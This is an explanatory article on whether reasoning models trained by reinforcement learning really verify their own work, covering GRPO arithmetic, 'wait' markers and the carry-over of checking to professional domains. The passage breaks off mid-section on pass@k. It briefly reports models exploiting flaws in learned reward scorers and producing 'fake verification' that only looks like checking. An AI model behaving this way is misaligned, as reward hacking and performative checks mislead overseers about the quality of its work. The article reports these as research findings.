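# Self-verification in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and whether it carries over to high-stakes professional work

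## What are reasoning models, and what counts as self-verification?

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working at length before giving a final answer. This working, called a trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of words on a hard problem. It often includes remarks a person might make when rechecking their work, such as "wait", "let me check that" and "alternatively". OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models widely known in 2024. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI kept o1's traces private, and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was the first highly capable reasoning model whose traces outsiders could read.

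Self-verification is when a model judges, without outside feedback, whether its own answer or a step towards it is correct. A model that did this reliably would be very useful in medicine, law or finance, where mistakes can do serious harm and a second expert is expensive. But much of these models' training uses mathematics and code, where a computer can grade the answer. A model may also write something that sounds like a check without actually checking its work.

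### How a base model becomes a reasoning model

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model does little besides continue text. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", for example, it might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Late in this pretraining, developers may add a stage called mid-training, which uses selected data that may already include worked reasoning.

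Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. The developers train the model to imitate good responses to prompts, after which it answers "Paris". These responses can also be long traces, often written by a stronger model, and a model that imitates enough of them will write long traces too.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts at a problem, without example answers to copy. A program checks each final answer, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. Lambert and colleagues coined the term in autumn 2024 in their work on Tülu 3, an open model. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The program extracts the final number from the response, compares it with 77, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs unit tests, which are small trials with known outputs. Lambert contrasts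 both with a request to explain opportunity cost, which has no definitive correct answer and requires a grader to weigh clarity and completeness.

Zero-RL applies RLVR directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-known example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces also grew longer, and it suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often, which the developers called an "aha moment".

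DeepSeek-R1, the model that most people used, had more complicated training. According to Marjanović and colleagues, the developers first fine-tuned the base model on a set of traces, some of them from R1-Zero and corrected by human annotators. They ran reinforcement learning on the result and used it to help build about 800,000 further examples. Then they went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on those examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. Newer recipes are even more complicated. Lambert describes developers who train several specialist models with reinforcement learning and then merge their skills into one model, using nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. So when a finished model writes "let me check", we can't tell from the words alone whether the habit comes from reward, from imitation, or from text that the base model read.

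### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1. GRPO scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem.

Let a model attempt one problem eight times. Two attempts end in the right answer and earn a reward of 1; the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. GRPO gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

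- correct attempt: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training then makes the tokens of the two correct attempts more probable and the tokens of the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to their advantages. Two further terms limit the size of each change and keep the model near a reference version of itself. The eight advantages add up to zero because each measures an attempt against the group's average. A single correct attempt among eight would have an advantage of +2.65. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

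Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, which doesn't depend on whether the attempt contains a check or whether the check is any good. Training therefore makes a check more likely only when the attempt containing it succeeds, and less likely when that attempt fails.

Suppose four of the eight attempts contain the phrase "let me check". If both correct attempts are among the four, the phrase's total is 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 ≈ +2.3, ignoring adjustments for length, and it becomes more common. If only one of the four is correct, the total is 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 ≈ 0 and the phrase's frequency barely changes. Over many problems, GRPO therefore favours habits that go along with success. This is a reasonable way to find useful checks, but it can also reinforce an idle "wait" that happened to appear in a correct attempt, because it receives the same +1.73 as a check that rescued the answer.

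DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a slight exception to the rule that only the final answer earns a reward. DeepSeek-AI also rewarded the model, with equal weight, for placing its reasoning between designated tags, regardless of what the reasoning contained.

An alternative to rewarding the outcome is a process reward, which scores each step. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off. An outcome reward is hard to cheat if the checker is sound, but it doesn't directly show which steps helped. A process reward does score the steps, but it usually relies on another trained model, which can be biased or exploited. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because, in its experience, large-scale training led the model to exploit the scorer's flaws.

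### Four things that go by the same name

In its reasoning trace, a model might multiply 17 by 24, get 398 instead of 408, and then write "wait, let me check that". Several quite different things might follow, and writers on the subject have called all of them self-verification.

The phrase itself is a reflection marker, a word or phrase that signals reconsideration. The model may write it and then continue with 398 without checking it. Markers are easy to count, which is probably why they are popular as evidence, but the count doesn't show whether the model checked its work.

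Checking behaviour is work that could expose an error. If a model has calculated 17 × 24 as 398, it could check the answer by computing 17 × 20 + 17 × 4, which gives 408. It could also repeat the original multiplication, make the same mistake and wrongly confirm 398. Marjanović and colleagues found something similar in DeepSeek-R1, which tends to return to a solution several times before finishing. Its repeated verifications can lack diversity, and they call its habit of re-examining earlier formulations "rumination".

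A model has accurate judgement if it tends to reject its wrong answers and accept its right ones, which can be tested only by comparing many of its verdicts with an answer key. Models do not seem to gain this ability automatically as they get better at solving problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small Qwen models to solve mathematics problems and then had them judge another model's solutions. Accuracy at judging barely changed in the smallest model (45.6% to 46.0%), fell in the middle one (59.8% to 55.2%) and rose in the largest (64.5% to 68.8%). This test is indirect, because the models were not judging their own solutions. The paper also tracked how well models judged their own answers during this training, and found that self-verification did not improve correspondingly as problem-solving improved,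 even on the same tasks. It uses the phrase "fake verification" for passages that look like checking but have little effect on the final answer.

Repair, more strictly called self-correction, means replacing 398 with 408 and then making any later changes this requires. It is a separate skill from noticing an error. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work by Tyen and colleagues, who found that language models could correct errors when told where the errors were.

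Reflection that turns a wrong answer into a right one is corrective, and reflection that leaves the answer unchanged is confirmatory. Confirmatory reflection cannot raise the score, but it is not necessarily wasted, because a right answer should survive a check. Both differ from external verification, which uses a check outside the model's own judgement, such as a unit test, a retrieved document or a colleague. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) cautions that chain-of-thought text is "an interface, not a guarantee of reasoning".

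### When a second look raises the score

A little arithmetic connects these skills to accuracy. Let *a* be the share of questions that the model gets right at first. When the first answer is wrong, the model flags it with probability *h*, and repairs a flagged wrong answer with probability *r*. When the first answer is right, the model flags it anyway with probability *f*, and spoils a flagged right answer with probability *b*. Then

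final accuracy = *a*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *a*)*hr*

The left-hand term represents the right answers that stay right after the model checks them, and the right-hand term represents the wrong answers that the model corrects. If *h* = *r* = *b* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1, the model catches half its errors, fixes half of those it catches, and raises a false alarm on one right answer in ten.

| Accuracy of first answers | Accuracy after the second look |
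|---|---|
| 60% | 67% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 88% |
| 95% | 91.5% |

The same checking that helps a moderately accurate model harms one that is already 95% accurate, because that model has few errors to correct and many right answers that checking could make wrong. Checking corrects 1.25% of all its answers but changes 4.75% from right to wrong.

To find the break-even point, set the gains against the losses. The second look adds (1 − *a*)*hr* and removes *afb*, so it pays when

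*hr* / *fb* > *a* / (1 − *a*), or equivalently *a* < *hr* / (*hr* + *fb*)

With the rates above, the limit is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05), or 83.3%. For a model that starts at 95% accuracy, the ratio on the right-hand side is 19. If its other rates stayed the same, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to below 2.6% before checking helped. This is a problem for high-stakes work, where people would want to use models that are already highly accurate.

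The rates in this example are invented to show how the parts interact. The formula also treats each rate as a constant, but a model is likely to be worst at catching errors on the questions it understands least, so *h* and *r* would drop on the questions where errors occur. The decomposition is standard. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) splits accuracy after correction into keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones, and Chen, Qu and Wang derive the same break-even condition in slightly different notation.

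*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the split to repeated rounds on a single question. If the rates stay fixed, the probability of a right answer approaches *hr* / (*hr* + *fb*), the same break-even point. With the illustrative rates, a model that starts at 80% rises towards 83.3%. A model that starts at 95% falls towards that same limit with each round, reaching 91.5% after one and 89.1% after two.

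### The early evidence, and two ways to misread a gain

Before 2025, the usual experiment was to ask a model a question, ask it to review its answer, and then ask again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, and for a while their title summed up the field's view. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review, a drop of eight questions in a sample of 200, and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell only from 75.9% to 74.7% on GSM8K after one review, but from 75.8% to 38.1% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. Huang and colleagues attributed the larger drop to wrong options that looked plausible and a review prompt that encouraged the model to change its answer.

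In a comparison condition, Huang and colleagues used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on GSM8K and GPT-3.5 to 84.3%. Stopping there sets *f* to zero in the formula. The models could correct some of their errors but lacked a way to tell which answers needed correction. Huang and colleagues concluded that language models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning".

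GPT-4's two drops are very close to the 95% example above, but this is a coincidence of round numbers. Many other combinations of the four rates would produce the same totals.

The conclusion has not held up as a general rule. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) ran similar two- and three-step reviews on newer models and found that, pooled across models, self-correction raised scores on every benchmark they used. The gains were largest on satisfiability puzzles, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula hold. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large's score on them rose from about 35% to 65%. It corrected half its wrong answers and changed 6% of its right ones to wrong, which puts its break-even point near 89%. On the multiple-choice part of a hard general reasoning benchmark, Claude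 Haiku 4.5 corrected 20% of its wrong answers but changed 38% of its right ones to wrong. Its break-even point was about 34%, and its score fell slightly, from 35.0% to 34.5%. Before-and-after results like these give only the products *hr* and *fb*. To separate noticing from fixing, an experimenter has to record the model's verdict before it revises.

These experiments also prompt the model for a separate review, whereas a reasoning model checks its work unprompted within a single trace. The formula can still apply if *a* is the accuracy of the first candidate answer in the trace, but results from one setting may not hold in the other.

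A rise in the score may also have nothing to do with checking. Chen, Qu and Wang show how answer format can produce one. If a model's first response runs out of space before it states an answer, the marking program counts it as wrong. If the second response then states the answer properly, the change is recorded as a "repair". They separated such cases from real changes of answer in five tests on two large models. The net contribution of changed answers was exactly zero, even though the measured gain was as high as 27.5 points. They describe that part of the study as underpowered, and most of their other tests used much smaller models.

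Gains from extra computation can also be mistaken for gains from self-verification. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% on GSM8K with one attempt and 88.2% when the experimenters took the most common answer from nine attempts, without the model reviewing any of them. When copies of the model debated one another, also using nine responses, the score was 83.0%. Anyone who credits a gain to self-verification needs to compare it with the gain from simple voting that uses the same amount of computation.

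### Why professional work is harder to check

All of these measurements need an answer key, and so does RLVR. Professional questions often lack one. Two competent specialists may disagree about a scan, and a contract clause may have no settled meaning until a court rules on it. It can take months to learn whether a diagnosis or a credit decision was right, and it may never become clear. Without a key, developers have less to base rewards on, and researchers have no direct way to estimate *h* or *f*.

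Some indirect evidence suggests that this matters for the checking itself. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy it is to verify answers to each sub-task in their reasoning benchmark. Sub-tasks rated easier to verify tended to gain more from self-correction (rank correlation 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). Those rated low on both verifiability and the amount of reasoning required, such as recommending films, tended to show no gain or a small loss. Recommending films is very different from medicine, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

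If the right answer depends on a missing fact, such as the result of a blood test that nobody ordered, *r* will stay near zero however many times the model rereads the notes. The sensible response to a flag is then to ask for the test or abstain (decline to answer). An abstention counts as a wrong answer in the accuracy formula.

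## Does reinforcement learning create checking behaviour or amplify it?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the natural test case because checking appeared without any fine-tuning on worked examples. Its starting point was DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters.

The origin of checking behaviour affects how developers could extend it to subjects without answer keys. If reinforcement learning creates the behaviour, models may have to learn it in mathematics and code and carry it over to those subjects. If it comes from text the model has read, developers could write examples of how a careful doctor or lawyer checks a conclusion, and train models on those.

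### What changed while R1-Zero trained

*DeepSeek-R1* appeared in January 2025, and a revised version was published in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek-AI claimed that R1-Zero "naturally developed" verification, reflection and the exploration of alternatives without being taught how to reason. The developers had deliberately skipped supervised fine-tuning because they hypothesised that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model tried. The early version gave R1-Zero's final AIME 2024 score as 71.0%, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats, but the revised version gives 77.9%.

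The published example of the "aha moment" comes from an intermediate version of the model, which was looking for the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After rearranging the problem into a fourth-degree equation, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started over. It then squared both sides, as it had the first time. The excerpt ends before the answer, so it shows the model going back over its work but not whether this helped.

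In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) tracked ten words that three people had picked as signs of reflection: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Their combined count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

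At step 8,200, the developers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they report that accuracy and response length both jumped as a result. The use of "wait" spiked at about the same point, so the longer limit may account for some of that increase.

Responses also grew about eightfold over the whole run. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero on the same 500 competition problems. Correct responses averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from R1-Zero, and incorrect ones grew from 1,039 to 8,206. If reflective words rose only five- to sevenfold, they may not have become more frequent relative to the length of the text. This comparison is rough, since the two teams used different problems and words like "but" probably make up much of the count of reflective words. Longer responses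 also can't explain the rise in "wait", which the model almost never used at first.

Longer responses do not necessarily contain more reflection. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO's objective divides each attempt's contribution by its length. If a wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58, the penalty per token is 0.0058 over 100 tokens but 0.00058 over 1,000. Long wrong answers are therefore penalised less per token than short ones, so wrong answers can grow longer without any benefit to the reasoning. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and a related one, their models stopped producing ever longer incorrect responses.

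### Reinforcement needs something to reinforce

GRPO's arithmetic also limits what "create" can mean. Suppose *n* of *G* attempts at a problem succeed, and that some habit, such as substituting the answer back into the equation, occurs in *k*⁺ of the successful attempts and *k*⁻ of the failed ones. Adding up the advantages of the attempts that contain the habit gives

√(*n*(*G* − *n*)) × (*k*⁺/*n* − *k*⁻/(*G* − *n*))

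For the earlier "let me check" example, this is √12 × (1 − 1/3) ≈ +2.3, as before. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) derives a rule of this kind, in which GRPO makes a habit more common if it occurs in a larger share of successes than of failures.

If no attempt contains the habit, the total is zero and GRPO does nothing to it directly. The habit might still appear later as a side effect of other changes to the model. But R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts (16 at each of 32 problems in each of 10,400 training steps), so a habit that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would have come up about 530 times even if it never became more common. Someone who read 500 responses from the base model would have had only a 5% chance of seeing it.

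A behaviour that was rare before reinforcement learning can look new afterwards. Whether training created or amplified it depends mostly on how common it was at the start, so telling the two apart requires measuring the base model.

### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues found reflective passages in responses from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting model for R1-Zero. In one response, the model wrote a stage direction, "awkward silence", followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another, it proposed checking for an error and going back over the problem's conditions.

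Their counting method was fairly careful. They left "wait" off their keyword list because it gave too many false positives, and kept phrases such as "recheck", "double-check" and "think again". Even these can mislead: one response said to "check again" as part of an ordinary trial-and-error search. Liu and colleagues therefore also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, look for reflection, and counted only the cases on which both methods agreed. Nearly all the base models they examined showed some, including the Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which many attempts to reproduce R1-Zero had used. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model did, so training does seem to have amplified the behaviour. (Whether the extra reflection made answers more accurate is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

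The Qwen2.5 models may also have been a poor choice for testing what reinforcement learning can do on its own. Liu and colleagues found that the models readily answered questions without the formatting that base models usually need. The mathematical versions scored about 60% higher, in relative terms, with no prompt template than with the traditional four worked examples. Liu and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data included questions joined to their answers, which would make these "base" models partly fine-tuned already.

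DeepSeek-AI's account in *Nature* is closer to the view that reinforcement learning amplifies existing behaviour than the phrase "naturally developed" suggests. According to the supplement, no synthetic data was deliberately added to the pretraining text, but the text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. It also included a great deal of mathematics and code, which exposed the base model to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". According to DeepSeek-AI, this let the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning then selected and improved the good ones.

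*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the American company Essential AI, looked for self-correction even earlier, during pretraining. Researchers put deliberate errors into chains of thought and tested whether a model could still reach the right answer, repeating the test at successive stages of pretraining. The ability appeared early and improved steadily. OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, showed it after pretraining on 4 trillion tokens. This is better evidence than a keyword count because the model has to overcome an actual mistake, but the setting is still artificial because the researchers inserted the mistake.

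The priming experiments in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) come closest to testing cause and effect. Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more. Before training, it already showed four behaviours that Llama mostly lacked: verifying, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

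Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on a small set of examples containing these habits before repeating the reinforcement learning. This time Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as examples with right ones, as long as they contained the habits. Further pretraining on mathematical web text, filtered to favour such behaviour, had a similar effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning needs the habits to be present already, at least in a 3-billion-parameter model playing one arithmetic game.

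*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), by Zeng and colleagues, provides some evidence on the other side. They ran zero-RL on ten base models from several families and reported an "aha moment" in small models outside the Qwen family. They also found that longer responses did not always come with more verification. Like Gandhi and colleagues, they used a language model to label the behaviours, a method that has problems.

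### Where the word "wait" comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. Across successive versions of a model, they tracked how often the word occurred, where in the sentence, and in what form. The study covers 120 models, and most of the measurements come from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

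The central result of Kou and colleagues comes from 18 zero-RL runs on base models that did not use the word "wait". The nine base models came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens, the threshold they had set in advance for near-absence. Other openers on their list, such as "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check", did not take its place.

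| Model and training | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, zero-RL (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, zero-RL (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| OLMo-3 7B, mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, zero-RL (released recipe) | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
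| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO after learning "wait" from examples | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

The first two rows use the same base model, but its starting scores differ because the prompts were different. After training, the model that learned by reinforcement learning and the one that imitated DeepSeek-R1 both score about 90%. The first wrote "wait" four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens, while the second wrote it about once every 300 tokens. Of 14 models that did not use the word before training on reasoning traces, 13 began using it. The exception, an NVIDIA model, started its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, presumably because its example traces did.

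The developers of OLMo-3, the successor to OLMo-2, have released versions from every stage of training, so researchers can track when the model starts using "Wait". The word was practically absent through ordinary pretraining, then jumped to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens in mid-training, when the developers added traces of models thinking. Accuracy on MATH-500 also rose sharply in that stage. This timing doesn't establish that the traces caused the increase in "Wait", because Kou and colleagues did not test whether it would happen without them.

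General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, was the only zero-RL run to acquire the word "wait". Its use rose from one occurrence in 434,190 tokens to 0.29 per 1,000, mostly in what looked like real self-corrections ("Wait, there's a discrepancy here"). The same recipe on a 14-billion-parameter base stayed just under the threshold. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word lay dormant in the smaller base, whose pretraining included a stage rich in reasoning and synthetic data. That fits the arithmetic above, since the smaller base did occasionally produce the word before RL.

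If a model already uses the word, the training recipe determines whether reinforcement learning makes it more or less frequent. The released zero-RL recipe for OLMo-3 more than doubled the word's frequency, and the one for MiMo-7B, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, raised it from 4.95 to 6.62. Kou and colleagues also trained the OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which omitted the term that keeps a model close to a reference version of itself. The word's frequency fell to 0.81 times its starting value, whereas it rose to 1.58 times after the same number of steps with the released recipe.

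In the released OLMo-3 run, the use of "wait" also became more perfunctory. Sentences beginning with it shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1, the comma after it often disappeared, and "wait, wait" became more common. One solution used the word 36 times, including in "Wait, 2 is 2/1." A few of those uses may be checks, but that one seems unlikely to have caught an error.

The last row of the table comes from an experiment in which Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 512 correct traces containing sentences that opened with "Wait", then applied GRPO. After GRPO, the word did not appear once in more than 3 million tokens. Responses also shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the 3,072-token limit and earned no reward, so training might have penalised length and removed "wait" only as a side effect. But the word disappeared just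 as completely when Kou and colleagues raised the limit to 8,192 tokens.

This shows that reward can remove a verbal habit that serves no purpose, but not that it would remove useful checking. The planted "Wait" was only a sentence opener, and Kou and colleagues replaced it with "Next" or left it out in matched versions of the traces.

A larger problem is that models may check their work without writing "wait". Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models favour phrases such as "double-check", "recheck" and "verify again". OLMo-2 7B corrected planted errors in Essential AI's tests, yet Kou and colleagues found that its base version rarely writes "wait" and that the models trained from it never do. The 18 runs therefore show that models can make large gains in mathematics without writing "wait", but they don't show how much silent or differently worded checking those models learned.

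### Does "wait" follow errors?

Kou and colleagues partly closed this gap with an injected-error test. For each problem, they took a series of correct steps and made a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue from both versions and recorded whether it wrote a revision marker within the next two sentences. If the model writes these markers regardless of whether there is an error, they should be equally common after both versions.

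They scored the results with two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people pick out faint signals. Let HR, the hit rate, be the share of continuations with a marker after an error, and FA, the false-alarm rate, the share with a marker after correct steps. Then

d′ = z(HR) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FA)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). A d′ of zero means that the marker doesn't distinguish errors from correct steps at all. The criterion, c, measures how readily the marker appears: the lower it is, the more often the model writes the marker whether or not anything is wrong.

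For the word "wait" alone, the released OLMo-3 run gave these results:

| | After an error | After correct steps | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After zero-RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

Kou and colleagues' preregistered outcome covered revision markers of every kind. On this outcome, d′ (sensitivity) rose from 0.57 to 1.09 and c (response bias) fell from 0.11 to −0.24. These values imply that the hit rate rose from about 57% to about 78%, and the false-alarm rate from about 35% to about 38%.

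This is probably the best evidence that reinforcement learning improves something about checking, rather than just making models write "wait" more often. The word became more closely tied to errors, although Kou and colleagues had expected it to lose its meaning through overuse, as words in human languages often do.

The false alarms still matter. If one step in 20 is wrong, then at the rates in the table only 11% of "waits" before training and 13% after it would follow an error, because correct steps are so much more common. A person who reads "wait" in a trace as a sign of an error would usually be mistaken.

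The test covers one training run and only arithmetic errors that the experimenters planted. A model can also produce a marker without fixing the mistake, so these rates are weak evidence of repair. Reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain when it followed fine-tuning on traces, as it does in most finished reasoning models: d′ rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model but fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in a 32-billion-parameter one.

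Kou and colleagues also tested the common practice of asking a language model to label reflection. Annotators with doctoral-level training read 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base model and its zero-RL version, without knowing which model produced each one, and agreed on which sentences revised earlier work. Weighted to match the full set of traces, their labels gave a revision rate of 1.3% before training and 15.9% after. One AI judge's labels showed a fall instead, from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it labelled many sentences from the base model as revisions where the annotators found almost none. A second AI judge's labels correctly showed a rise, from 1.5% to 12.9%.

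The audit covered only sixty sentences, and Kou and colleagues treat it as descriptive. But it gives some reason to doubt evidence of early reflection that rests on an AI judge alone, because a judge that overcounts revision in base models would make reflection look inherited when training had increased it. If the human labels are right, real revision became about twelve times as common in this run, an amplification so large that it begins to resemble creation.

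### The case for emergence

None of the 18 runs used a model larger than 32 billion parameters, and size may change the answer. DeepSeek-AI's early attempts with 7- and 16-billion-parameter base models failed. As responses grew longer, these models repeated themselves and could not use the extra length to reason better. DeepSeek-AI reports in its supplement that it saw substantial gains only from models with 32 billion parameters or more.

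In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero-RL to a trillion-parameter base model. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, it scored 89.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 71.2% for a 104-billion-parameter model trained in the same way. They report that the larger model verified its work and laid out its reasoning clearly without a hand-designed reward, whereas the smaller model needed one to do so.

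A good example of self-verification comes from a problem that asks how much liquid is in a cylindrical tank lying on its side, 20 feet long and 8 feet in diameter, filled to a depth of 2 feet. The model worked out the area by integration, then put the same numbers into the standard formula for a horizontal cylinder. Both methods gave 320π/3 − 80√3, or about 197 cubic feet. The second method could have exposed a mistake because it was different from the first.

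But this is one chosen example. Tang and colleagues don't report how often the model checked its work, or compare it with the base model before training. The same habit might have appeared in one base-model response in 50 or one in 50,000, which would support quite different conclusions about the effect of training. The difference between the two model sizes is suggestive, but a larger base model could have learned more checking from its pretraining data.

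Other habits of the same model also suggest the influence of its pretraining text. When it detected an error, it sometimes wrote "brain fart" or a mild swear word, and it called its own ideas "genius". Nobody rewarded those phrases, and Tang and colleagues attribute them to internet forums in the pretraining text. They also conclude that pretraining sets a rigid upper bound that reinforcement learning "cannot fundamentally transcend". This seems to conflict with their claim that self-verification emerged spontaneously, but the two are consistent if "spontaneously" means only that no one rewarded the behaviour directly.

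Tang and colleagues give another reason not to infer much from long traces. In their experiments on the 104-billion-parameter model, responses to easy problems that the model already solved at the first attempt kept getting longer during training. The growth came from a version of the objective that did *not* divide by length, and dividing by length kept response length flat. This is the opposite of what Liu and colleagues' analysis implies. I don't think the two results are easy to reconcile, but in both cases the objective can make traces longer when the problem doesn't require it.

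DeepSeek-AI tried to rule out inherited reasoning by running zero-RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1 came out. The model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek-AI concluded that a model can develop advanced reasoning strategies by itself. The score shows that reinforcement learning helped, but Kou and colleagues' runs show that scores can rise a long way without visible reflection. The model may also have learned self-correction from human writing in its training data, since people were writing "wait, that's wrong" in mathematics forums long before o1.

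Abdulsalam and colleagues offer better evidence that reward can build something new, from an experiment in which they controlled everything their model had read. They trained a small model from scratch on strings of symbols and rules for rewriting them. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". They then had it reduce long strings to a single symbol and rewarded only the final result. On the harder problems, the ordinary solution of applying one rule at a time was too long for the 256 tokens the model could use.

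During reinforcement learning, the model got around this by combining rules. For example, it can learn to combine the two rules above and turn "bae" directly into "a". The model began using such shortcuts more often about 5,000 iterations into training, and by about iteration 12,500, it used them more often than single-rule steps. The pretraining text had never contained these shortcuts as single steps. The pretrained model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts per problem, whereas the model trained with reinforcement learning solved many of them within 16 attempts.

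Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried a simpler method, training the model to imitate only its own successful attempts. The resulting model used plenty of shortcuts, but many were invalid, because an attempt can contain a bad step and still reach the right answer. GRPO also learns from failed attempts, where bad steps are more common, so it suppressed them. By the same logic, GRPO ought to be able to separate useful checks from useless ones if the useless ones appear more often in failed attempts.

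The result carried over to Qwen3-4B, which Abdulsalam and colleagues trained to simplify logical circuits. The trained model correctly applied one shortcut that nobody had demonstrated or required, in seven of the nine circuits where they tested it. So reinforcement learning can lead a model to combine steps it already knows into new procedures.

The shortcuts still depended on their parts being present in the pretraining text. They hardly developed when the text contained the same proportion of reducing steps but fewer of them in a row. The shortcuts are also not checks. A tight token limit rewards a model for compressing its work, while checking makes the work longer. No one has yet run an equally controlled experiment in which the new behaviour is verification.

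### Discovery or sharpening?

Abdulsalam and colleagues were responding to a wider dispute, which turns on a measure called pass@k: the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A problem that the model solves on 1% of attempts scores 1% at pass@1 and 92% at pass@256. Pass@*k* therefore measures what a model can do at all when *k* is high, and what it does reliably when *k* is low.

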